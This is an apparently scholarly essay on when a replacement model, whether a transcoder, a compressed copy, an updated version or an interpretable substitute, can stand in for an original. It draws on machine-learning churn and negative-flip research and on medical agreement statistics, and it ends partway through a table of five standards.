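Training may favor cross-layer transcoders that reproduce the original model's outputs through different steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its first layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and its second layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A transcoder that followed these steps would need one active feature in each layer. But a single cross-layer "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's, so no feature in the second layer would need to be active.

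The training penalty favours the shortcut. For each active feature, Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on

tanh(*c* × length of the feature's combined output × activity of the feature)

where *c* is a constant and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose each output has length 1 and both features are equally active. Two separate features then cost twice as much as one. A single feature that writes to both layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, because lengths at right angles add like the sides of a triangle. It therefore costs at most 71% as much as the two separate features, and close to 50% where tanh has levelled off.

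The shortcut would also require the features for Houston, San Antonio and every other Texas city to write "Austin" directly. This would add little to the penalty, because those features already exist to write "Texas", and the penalty counts only the features active on a given text.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case involving a prompt about capitals and countries. Transcoders trained separately for each layer revealed a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, and it is correct if the later layers only strengthen the same signal. But the researchers also saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and they acknowledge that the cross-layer version misrepresents the original network if that interaction happens there too.

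Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two small cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers resembled the original model's neurons least. They call this result preliminary, and it is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because a feature can be accurate without resembling any single neuron.

Researchers build a transcoder to learn how the original model reaches its answers, not just to reproduce outputs that the model already produces. Even a transcoder that matches the original's output on every input does not fully show how the model reaches its answers if it is missing a step.

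A missing step can also lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. Given a prompt to imagine that Dallas is in California, a model that works in two steps might answer "Sacramento", while the shortcut would still produce "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues point out that even zero error on the training text would not rule out large errors on other inputs. They try to reduce this risk by training on varied text and matching every layer as well as the final output.

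### Prompts on which the explanation fails

The local replacement model matches the original on every prompt, but for some prompts its features explain almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model correctly continues with "Sally". The features show that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not how the model found it, because the search happens in the attention patterns that the method freezes.

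The same gap appears when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The features connect the answer "B" to a signal that option B is correct, but they don't show how the model produced that signal. In a third case, a request for harmful software used scrambled spelling. The model refused, but nearly everything the researchers could trace at the scrambled words led back to error terms, which have no interpretation.

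A method can therefore have a good average and still be useless on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues score each prompt by how much of the influence on the answer passes through features rather than error terms. A low score would flag the scrambled request, but not necessarily the other two prompts, where features carry the signal and the important computation happens in attention.

Averages can also hide failures when researchers combine results from many prompts into one circuit, a set of features that is supposed to carry out a task. Mao and colleagues describe a group of features in a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model that helps the model extract facts from conversations. The group appeared in 45 of the 60 prompts set aside for testing. They traced only prompts where the model extracted the fact correctly, so on the other 15 it must have succeeded without that group or with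 a part of it too weak for the method to keep.

Mao and colleagues also test a circuit by switching off its ten most common features and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer falls, compared with switching off random features. For the smallest model's decisions about stored facts, the average difference was 26 percentage points. That average could come from a loss of 26 points on every prompt, which would mean the circuit contributes to every decision, or from a total loss on about a quarter of the prompts and no effect on the rest, which would mean it explains only some of them. The researchers plot the individual prompts alongside the averages, so readers can check how widely the effect varies.

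## Raising agreement with the original, and predicting where it fails

A replacement that always agreed with the original would repeat all of its mistakes, and every correction adds to churn. The best update for users disagrees with the original only where the original is wrong.

Bagging and twin-bootstrap training make models from separate training runs more alike, but they don't train a replacement to match a particular original. Distillation does, but the replacement also learns the original's mistakes and rarely agrees with it fully. Other methods use the training labels to decide where the replacement should imitate the original most.

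### Relabelling the training examples

Cormier and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in 2016. It applies to tasks with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and to models whose score is positive for one class and negative for the other. The developer runs the old model on every training example and replaces the label before training the new model:

new label = α × old score + (1 − α) × correct label, if the old model was right

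new label = ε × correct label, if the old model was wrong

The developer chooses α and ε between 0 and 1. With both at 0.5, two examples whose correct label is +1 work out as follows:

| Old model's score | Old model's answer | Calculation | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | right | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 | +0.7 |
| −0.6 | wrong | 0.5 × 1 | +0.5 |

On the first example, the new label lies between the old score and the correct label, so the new model learns partly to reproduce the old score. On the second, the new label leaves out the old score. Blending it in would have given a label of +0.2, or 0 if the old model had been fully confident in its mistake (a score of −1), and a label of 0 favours neither class. The label of +0.5 still points to the correct class, but more weakly than the usual +1, so training pushes the new model away from the old one less strongly. In one experiment, lowering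 ε reduced churn further but also shrank the gain in accuracy.

The tests covered three datasets and three standard learning algorithms. The second version of each model had 25% more training examples than the first and three to seven additional features. Relabelling reduced churn in all nine combinations, to between 54% and 86% of its usual level, with a median of 75%. The second version's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

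Lower churn often made an improvement easier to confirm. For one classifier trained on Twitter data, the ratio of wins to losses rose from 1.35 to 1.77, and the chance that 100 labelled differences would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%. But the ratio fell in three of the nine cases, because relabelling removed a larger share of the wins than of the losses.

Cormier and colleagues also tried to prepare the first version for later updates. They trained 30 models in a row, each on a random 80% of the examples with a few features missing, and used each model to relabel the data for the next. This brought average churn down to 72% of its usual level, compared with 75% for a single round of relabelling, a small gain for 30 extra rounds of training. Strong imitation could also hurt accuracy, which dropped sharply in one experiment once α exceeded 0.8.

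### Imitating the original more where it was right

Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims to reduce errors and negative flips together. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + weight × distance between the two models' raw scores

The weight is larger for training images that the old model classified correctly. To test different weights, the researchers trained the same small network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. The first network had an error rate of 30.2%. The last column below follows from the error rates and the share of answers broken.

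| Weight where the old model was right | Weight where it was wrong | New error rate | Right answers broken | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 31.1% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 21 | 1 | 33.6% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

Imitating the old model only where it was right (the second row) helped little. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model needs all the examples to learn how the old one behaves. In the best setting, the new model imitated the old one on every example, but six times as strongly where the old one was right. This cut negative flips by almost two thirds and barely changed the error rate.

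Corrections also fell by about two thirds. This matters little when both networks come from the same recipe, because the second would not have been more accurate anyway. It matters more in a real upgrade. When the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, ordinary training broke 4.9% of the answers and corrected 9.3%, while focal distillation broke 2.9% and corrected 6.8%. Focal distillation therefore avoided new errors on 2.0% of images but gave up corrections on 2.5%, which left the new network 0.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training did. That may still be worthwhile if users mind a broken answer more than they value a corrected one.

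Ensembles did better on both counts. The researchers trained two groups of 16 ResNet-18 networks independently and averaged the scores within each group. Each group had an error rate of about 26%, but switching from one to the other changed only 1.7% of answers from right to wrong. Adding networks kept reducing these negative flips after the error rate had levelled off. However, every prediction requires running 16 networks.

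Negative flips are harder to reduce in some updates. In another test, the old model could recognise 500 classes and the new one 1,000, so there were more ways to misclassify images from the original classes. Focal distillation reduced negative flips on those images only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

### Language-model updates

Many companies adapt a general language model to a task by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. When the general model changes, they have to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adds a second round of training to make the updated system more compatible with the old one.

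This round starts from the new adapter and goes through the training text token by token. If the adapted model's first choice for the next token is correct, the loss pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary updated model. If it is wrong, the loss pulls them towards the old model's, so the method also discourages changes from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have learned to cope with familiar mistakes, so a model that cannot give the right answer should at least stay consistent with the old one.

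The results depended heavily on the update. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy, ordinary / MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary / MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% / 79.5% | 10.3% / 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% / 79.3% | 11.6% / 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% / 77.9% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
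| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% / 50.7% | 5.9% / 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% / 27.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% |

The first row is the paper's best result, a 40% reduction in negative flips. But accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, which by itself reduces negative flips. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which corrects for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from higher accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combines what the two models have learned, much like an ensemble.

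In the last row, the old model was too weak to be worth imitating. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the math problems, and training its successor to imitate it lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points without noticeably reducing negative flips. The researchers also warn that the method could carry over the old model's biases. They tested neither this nor updates that change how the model splits text into tokens.

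### When separate training runs agree without coordination

All of these methods except ensembles need the original's outputs during training. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask when two models will agree although each was trained on its own sample from the same source. They study models that predict a number, and they measure disagreement by the mean squared difference between the predictions. Their proofs start from an identity:

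mean squared difference = 2 × (first model's error + second model's error − 2 × error of their average)

Here "error" means mean squared error. Suppose the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16. The average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which is the square of the gap between 8 and 14.

Two models can therefore disagree only to the extent that averaging them would reduce the error. If both are already nearly as good as any model that could contain their average, they must nearly agree. For neural networks, the average of two networks with *n* units each is itself a network with 2*n* units, because the two can run side by side. This leads to a limit:

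mean squared difference ≤ 4 × (best error with *n* units − best error with 2*n* units + shortfall)

The shortfall is how far each trained network may be from the best network of its size. If the shortfall is small and doubling the size would hardly reduce the error, the two networks make similar predictions. Even two inaccurate networks agree if averaging their predictions would not reduce the error.

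Eaton and colleagues prove similar limits for three other procedures. For decision trees that predict numbers, doubling the permitted depth replaces doubling the network. For stacking, which trains several models and fits a linear formula to combine their predictions, the limit depends on how much doubling the number of models would help. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error, the limit halves when the number of steps doubles, as long as every step finds nearly the best small model to add.

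The guarantee for neural networks is weaker than it may sound. It assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size across all possible designs, which ordinary training does not ensure. The error curve must also be very flat for the guarantee to ensure close agreement. Suppose the models estimate the probability of default, and doubling their size would reduce the squared error by only 0.01. Even if both networks were the best possible for their size, the limit on their mean squared difference would be 0.04, which allows a typical gap of 20 percentage points between their estimates.

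Making the models larger may flatten the curve slowly. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which the remaining benefit of size shrinks as a power of size, with exponents from 0.05 to 0.5. Halving the remaining benefit takes a network four times as large if the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as large if it is 0.05.

Even a tight limit on the difference between the two models' estimates would not rule out churn, because close estimates can still fall on opposite sides of a bank's lending threshold.

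The identity holds for any two models, including a neural network and a decision tree. If each has a mean squared error of 0.20 and the average of their predictions has an error of 0.19, their mean squared difference is 0.04. So when an original and an equally accurate replacement disagree a lot, averaging their predictions would be more accurate than using either alone. This helps little if someone wants a readable model, because the average still includes the network.

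### Compression without any change

A developer who only needs a smaller file can have complete agreement with the original model. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes DFloat11, a format that shrinks language models by about 30% and restores every weight exactly.

The method removes waste from the usual 16-bit format, which uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its rough size) and seven for its remaining digits. Eight bits can represent 256 exponents, but only about 40 occur in the models the researchers examined, and a few of those are far more common than the rest. Giving the common exponents shorter codes cuts the average exponent length to fewer than three bits, and the total to about 11 bits per weight.

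The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, shrinks from 812 to 551 gigabytes. It then fits on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips, while the uncompressed model needs two. The software restores the weights of each block of layers just before using them and discards the restored copy afterwards. This adds a fixed delay to each pass through the model, so it matters most when the model processes few inputs at once.

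Perfect agreement means giving up much of the possible saving, since a 4-bit copy can be less than a third of the original's size. The guarantee also covers only the weights. If a developer uses the freed memory to process more inputs at once, rounding differences could still change a few answers, as they do when an uncompressed model's batch size changes.

A replacement of a different form can't use this method. DFloat11 matches the original because the chip does the original's calculations with the original's weights. A decision tree or a transcoder does different calculations, so it has no original weights to restore. A retrained network can't use the method either, because its weights are the same kind but have different values. The method also doesn't make the model easier to understand, because the restored network is the same as the original.

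### Predicting which answers an update will break

The original model's margin is a useful guide to which answers a compressed copy will change, because compression mostly changes close decisions. It is harder to predict which answers an update will change. Yan and colleagues found that images which became negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but that uncertainty did not clearly separate them from other images.

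Sheng and Lu tested various warning signs of negative flips on six updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They judged each sign by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that did not flip. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sign scores 1.

Only the old model's confidence is available before the new model exists. Across five updates within a model family, low confidence on questions the old model got right predicted negative flips, where the new model gets the question wrong, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro and 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, so for some updates low confidence was no better than guessing. The HumanEval figures are imprecise because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips.

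Running both models on an input shows whether their answers differ, but not which answer is right. The new model's confidence was the best sign of a negative flip on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough on simpler math. On harder math and programming, it helped more often to compare the two models, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. No sign was best for every task or update, and combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

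The strongest results also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, and a deployed system lacks that information. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among those questions, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, and every error it makes on a question the old model got right is a negative flip. Among all questions, many of its errors are ones the old model made too, and confidence cannot separate these from negative flips.

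Sheng and Lu then sent the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also undoes some corrections. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval (three of 164 problems), and they had picked the warning sign after seeing the results. A company using this approach would also have to keep the old model running.

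### Disagreement between two copies as a warning

Churn might be useful if it showed which answers are wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on small language models that a person might run at home. An 8-bit copy of the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the answer counts as doubtful if a copy with fewer bits gives it a low probability.

For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this score detected the 8-bit copy's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684 on 4,199 questions. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the options, reached 0.682 and does not require a second copy. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.009 to +0.011. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the score reached 0.766 and the entropy reached 0.767.

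The two scores largely measure the same thing. Their rank correlation was 0.83 in the smaller model, as expected if rounding mainly affects answers the model was already unsure of. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them. With 3-bit weights, one version of the disagreement score predicted in the wrong direction, because the 3-bit copy was nearly guessing and disagreed most with the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was confident.

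The second copy in the main test used 6-bit weights. For the smaller model, it changed 15.8% of the answers and scored 49.8%, compared with 49.5% for the 8-bit copy. If the two copies disagreed, a user would learn that the question was a close call, but could not assume that the 8-bit answer was worse.

Changing the question worked better than changing the weights. Khan and T shifted each answer option by one place, ran the 8-bit copy again, and measured how much probability it still gave to the answer it had first chosen. This raised the AUROC to 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger one. The extra run reads about a third more data than a run of the 6-bit copy. Its score was much less closely related to entropy, so it probably detects errors that the model's confidence misses.

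## Should a faithful replacement have to agree on every input?

Better training can lower churn, but someone still has to decide how much churn is acceptable. One view is that a replacement is faithful, meaning that people may treat it as the original for a stated purpose, only if it gives the original's answer on every input. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A developer offers the replacement as a stand-in for one particular network, not just as another model that does the same task.
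2. People then rely on it for single inputs, for example to explain why the network refused one person a loan.
3. Equal accuracy leaves open what the two models answer on any single input.

Therefore, the developer has to show agreement input by input.

The premises support the conclusion if it means that developers must compare individual answers as well as scores, but not if it means that they must find no differences at all. Someone might reasonably rely on a replacement that matches the original 99% of the time if they can tolerate a 1% risk of a wrong explanation. Nobody can test every possible input to a language model, so requiring proof that the two models agree on every input would rule out almost everything except an exact copy of the weights.

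### Discarding the original

An interpretable model can replace a network instead of approximating it. Rudin (2018) argues for this option in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or whose owner keeps it secret. If a court or hospital makes its decisions with a readable model, each decision comes with its own explanation, and the model doesn't have to match a black box's outputs because no black box is in use.

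Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. For the same task, an algorithm called CORELS produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her proposal doesn't require the two models to agree about each person.

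Requiring a replacement to agree with the original on every input could do harm. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But readable models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these led to significant improvements. A replacement trained to match an earlier model could have preserved the errors.

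Discarding the black box helps only with future decisions. If a judge detained someone last year because of a COMPAS score, three rules that the judge never used can't explain that decision. Researchers who study a language model because millions of people already use it can't discard it, and they seldom have a readable model that performs as well.

A readable model may also be less transparent than it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers have to verify. Some researchers treated attention patterns as built-in explanations of a language model's answers, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the patterns reflect the model's reasoning. A model made of three if-then rules passes this check easily because the rule that applies to an input is the whole computation.

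Rudin sets a stricter standard than most for an interpretable model offered as an explanation of a black box. She argues that the explanation is wrong on any input where the two models disagree, so an interpretable model that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs gives wrong explanations for the other 10%. She concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

That conclusion is too strong if people can still run the original, because they can give both models the same input and check whether the answers match. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 17% churn, a user could reject the replacement's explanations for the 170 answers that differ and consider them for the other 830. Mismatches are much more dangerous when the original is too expensive or too secret to run, because users can't tell which explanations to reject.

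### Uses that need only totals

Some users never look at individual predictions. Suppose a hospital predicts which of 1,000 patients will return within a month, but only to decide how many beds to keep free. If a new model predicts a return for one patient instead of another, the hospital still keeps the same number of beds free.

Equal accuracy isn't enough even for this purpose. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients will return. One model wrongly flags 100 patients who won't return and misses 100 who will, so it predicts 400 returns. Another wrongly flags 200 and misses none, so it predicts 600. Both are 80% accurate, but the hospital would keep 50% more beds if it used the second. The hospital should compare the models' predicted totals, which it can do without labels.

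Another objection is that some of the original's answers depend on the random seed used in training. If retraining with a new seed changes 15% of the answers, a replacement that matches the original on every input has to copy those answers too.

This is a good objection if a researcher wants to know what networks of a certain kind usually learn. She could train several copies and require the replacement to match them only where they agree with one another. But a loan applicant is rejected by one particular network. If a network trained from another seed would have approved him, he has a strong reason to want to know, and a replacement that gave the typical answer would hide it.

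The same applies to safety checks on a deployed model. Some of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT relied on shortcuts far more than others, so a replacement that matched the average copy would have misled anyone who had deployed the worst one.

### What equal accuracy rules out in practice

Compressed copies that nearly keep the original model's accuracy usually disagree with it far less often than the two accuracies would allow. Dutta and colleagues tested an 8-bit copy of Llama2-7b that changed 16.9% of the original's right answers on MMLU and 24.5% of its wrong ones, or about 21% of all answers. Both models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so they could have disagreed on every question. The same method did much more damage to Yi-34b, where it changed 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones. But the original Yi-34b got about three quarters of the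 questions right, so these changes must have lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and the copy was not equally accurate.

Even so, a nearly unchanged score doesn't guarantee low churn. When Dutta and colleagues removed more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, its MMLU accuracy changed little at first, but flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Flip rates also varied by task, with two quantization methods producing rates of 2% to 4% on trivia questions and 12% to 30% on school math problems.

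Retraining is less reassuring. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then measured the share of the first model's correct answers that the second kept, which they call the compatibility score. For one type of classifier that predicted deaths in hospital, the score was only 40%, although the second model was better overall.

That figure needs caution because the published scores may measure something slightly different from the paper's definition. The paper says the score is 0 if all of the second model's errors are new, but this doesn't follow from its formula. In the 1,000-question example, a replacement whose 200 errors were all new would still keep 600 of the original's 800 correct answers and score 75%.

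Developers can often predict that a lightly compressed copy will have low churn, but only because researchers have already compared many such copies with their originals, input by input.

### Whether agreement is enough

A lookup table could store the network's answer to each of 1,000 test questions. It would have the network's accuracy and no churn on that test, but it would have no answer to any other question, as testing it on a few new inputs would show.

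A replacement that agrees with the original on every input is enough for some purposes but not others. If a lending network uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and a table could list the network's answer to every one. A bank could use the table instead of the network and make the same decisions. A rejected applicant could look up other rows to find out which fact, if changed, would have got her the loan. But the table contains none of the network's intermediate steps, so it would not help an engineer who wants to edit those steps or predict the effect of further training.

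Jacovi and Goldberg argue that much research on explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The complete table is a counterexample, because it matches every prediction without sharing the reasoning. Trained models can come close to this too. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic an original's predictions while giving different explanations.

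The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce many of the same predictions. Chlenski and colleagues likewise found that the language models they compared often gave similar answers that depended on different sentences.

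It is safer to assume that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions than to assume the reverse. If they do, a mismatch reveals a difference in reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg infer from this that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it interprets. But even the same network can change a few nearly tied answers when it runs twice, so mismatches count against a replacement only if there are more of them than between two runs of the original.

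A replacement could be right exactly where the original is wrong. If both are 50% accurate on four-choice questions, they do the task equally well but never give the same answer. The replacement is therefore wrong on every question as an explanation of the original.

On yes-or-no questions, this replacement would always give the opposite of the original's answer, so anyone who knew this could work out all of the original's answers. For a researcher, a known and reliable rule for translating one model's answers into the other's can be as good as agreement, but it would not help a user who simply reads the answer.

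### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness unproductive. An interpretation loses information by simplifying a model, so the two will differ on some inputs. Researchers can keep refuting methods with counterexamples and never learn which methods are good enough to use.

They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work for judging film reviews but fail for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to single inputs. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 questions are on history and 300 are on law, and 7 of the 170 disagreements are on history and 163 are on law. The replacement then agrees with the original on 99% of the history questions and 46% of the law questions. A researcher could use it to study the original's answers on history, although someone who saw only the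 overall figure of 83% might think it mediocre everywhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct labels, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes. Of the 1,000 questions, the original got 800 right and 200 wrong. The replacement gives the same answer as the original on 740 of the 800 (92.5%), but on only 90 of the 200 (45%). Anyone who used the replacement to study the original's mistakes would see a different answer more than half the time.

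An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighted words looked sensible, and so would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

The paper does not specify how much faithfulness is enough and leaves formal criteria to future research. Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades.

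### How medicine compares an old test with a new one

Doctors often want to replace one method of measurement with a cheaper or safer one, and usually neither gives the true value. Researchers used to compare the two methods by reporting their correlation. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected that methods can correlate perfectly without agreeing. For example, skinfold calipers measure a double layer of fat. If one clinic records the full thickness and another records half, their readings have a correlation of 1 but always differ by a factor of two.

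To demonstrate a better approach, they measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94. They then subtracted each person's reading on the small meter from the reading on the large one. The differences had a mean of −2.1 litres per minute and a standard deviation of 38.8. About 95% of differences should lie within two standard deviations of the mean, a range that Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement:

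limits of agreement = −2.1 ± 2 × 38.8 = −79.7 to 75.5 litres per minute

The mean difference resembles the difference in accuracy between two models, because gains and losses cancel in both. The limits show how far the two readings could differ for a single patient. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 litres per minute would not affect treatment but one of 100 probably would, and they recommend deciding in advance how large a difference is acceptable. They considered the limits for these meters too wide. For a new oxygen sensor, the limits were −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, which they considered narrow enough to replace the old sensor with the new one.

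In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, a look back at this work, Altman and Bland write that the question was how closely two methods agree, not whether they do.

An old method that gives inconsistent readings limits how closely any new method, even a perfect one, can agree with it. Everyone in the demonstration used each meter twice. Two readings from the large meter could differ by about 43 litres per minute, and two from the small meter by about 56. These errors alone would produce limits of agreement of about ±50 litres per minute between the meters, so they account for much of the disagreement but not all.

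COMPAS may have the same weakness. Rudin considers what would happen if the people who enter its 130 or more factors made mistakes 1% of the time. About 73% of forms would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and scoring the same person again could give a different result.

### Testing whether two methods are interchangeable

Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber (2007), in *Assessing individual agreement*, propose that two methods are interchangeable if their results for the same person are as similar as repeated results from one method. They took the idea from US guidelines for judging whether two drugs are equivalent. Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests*, apply it to medical scans. When the result is a category, they calculate

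excess disagreement = chance that two old results agree − chance that an old and a new result agree

The new test passes if the excess is reliably below a limit set in advance. Obuchowski and colleagues contrast this with a less demanding standard, under which the new test only has to perform as well overall, even if results for individual patients differ. Comparing two models by accuracy alone applies the less demanding standard.

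One example is choosing the size of an artificial heart valve from a scan. An expert measured 109 patients by hand twice, and both measurements led to the same size for 103 of them, or 94.5%. A semi-automatic method led to the same size as the manual one 87.6% of the time. Most patients would therefore get the same size with either method, but switching methods would change the choice more often than repeating the manual measurement would, by 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 12.2).

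The test is lenient when the old method is inconsistent. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* (Zanchi, Richard and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a shorter set of spine scans could replace the standard set and cut scanning time from about seven minutes to four. Three radiologists read both sets for 50 patients. On wear at the edges of the vertebrae, two readers agreed 66.5% of the time when both used the standard set, and 67.3% when one of them used the shorter set. The shorter set passed the test, which allowed agreement to fall by up to 5 percentage points, even though about a third of the readings differed.

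Most of that disagreement came from differences between the radiologists. For the same kind of wear, kappa was 0.39 between two radiologists who both used the standard set, but 0.79 when one radiologist used both sets. A more sensitive study would have compared each radiologist's reading of the shorter set with her own repeated readings of the standard set, but the radiologists read each set only once.

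To apply this test to models, we have to decide what counts as repeating the original. Suppose a compressed copy disagrees with the original on 4% of inputs. Rerunning the original weights might change 1% of answers, which would give the copy an excess disagreement of 3 points. Retraining with a new seed might change 15%, in which case the copy agrees with the original more often than a retrained model does. The rerun is the better baseline for a user who needs a stand-in for one particular network, and the retrained model is better for a user who would have accepted any network from the same recipe.

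Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, add that the new test has to be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one supplied. The images that the shorter spine protocol omits also help doctors assess bone marrow, so the remaining images would have to be enough for that too. By the same reasoning, a compressed model that keeps the original's first choices but changes its probabilities can't replace the original in software that uses the probabilities.

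They also warn against treating the old test as the truth, because the new one may be right when the two differ. A new test often makes the same errors as the old one, so scoring it against the old one can greatly exaggerate its accuracy.

### The same test for AI that replaces people

Researchers already use interchangeability to decide whether software can replace human judgment. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* (Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. When the program was compared with the average of three experts, the limits of agreement were 13.1 months in one direction and 16.6 months in the other. The researchers still judged it interchangeable with the experts, because the experts differed even more from one another. The evidence is weaker for boys alone, because the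 confidence interval included values at which the program would have differed from the experts more than they differed from one another.

Language models increasingly label data in place of people, often on questions that have no objectively correct answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn and accepts it if it does well enough against at least half of them, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical.

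Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, do not require a replacement to agree on every input. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's label, and measure how much agreement among the labels changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original value. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement after the replacement must be at least 0.56.

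Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The figure rose to 95 when the researchers used the best of several prompts for each combination, although choosing the prompt by its results may make the models look better than they would on new data. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators. Because the test uses no correct labels, it can't detect a mistake that the model shares with most people.

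### Five standards for one replacement

The replacement in the 1,000-question example has the same accuracy as the original, 80%, and 17% churn. Suppose a retrained copy of the original has 15% churn. Whether the replacement is good enough depends on the standard:

| Standard | Result on the 1,000 questions | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | fails, because 170 answers differ | running the same model in less memory, or reproducing past decisions |
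| Churn no greater than a retrained copy's | fails narrowly, with 170 changes against 150 | routine retraining, where users already accept this much change |
| No negative flips | fails, because 60 correct answers become wrong | updates for people who rely on the original's correct answers |
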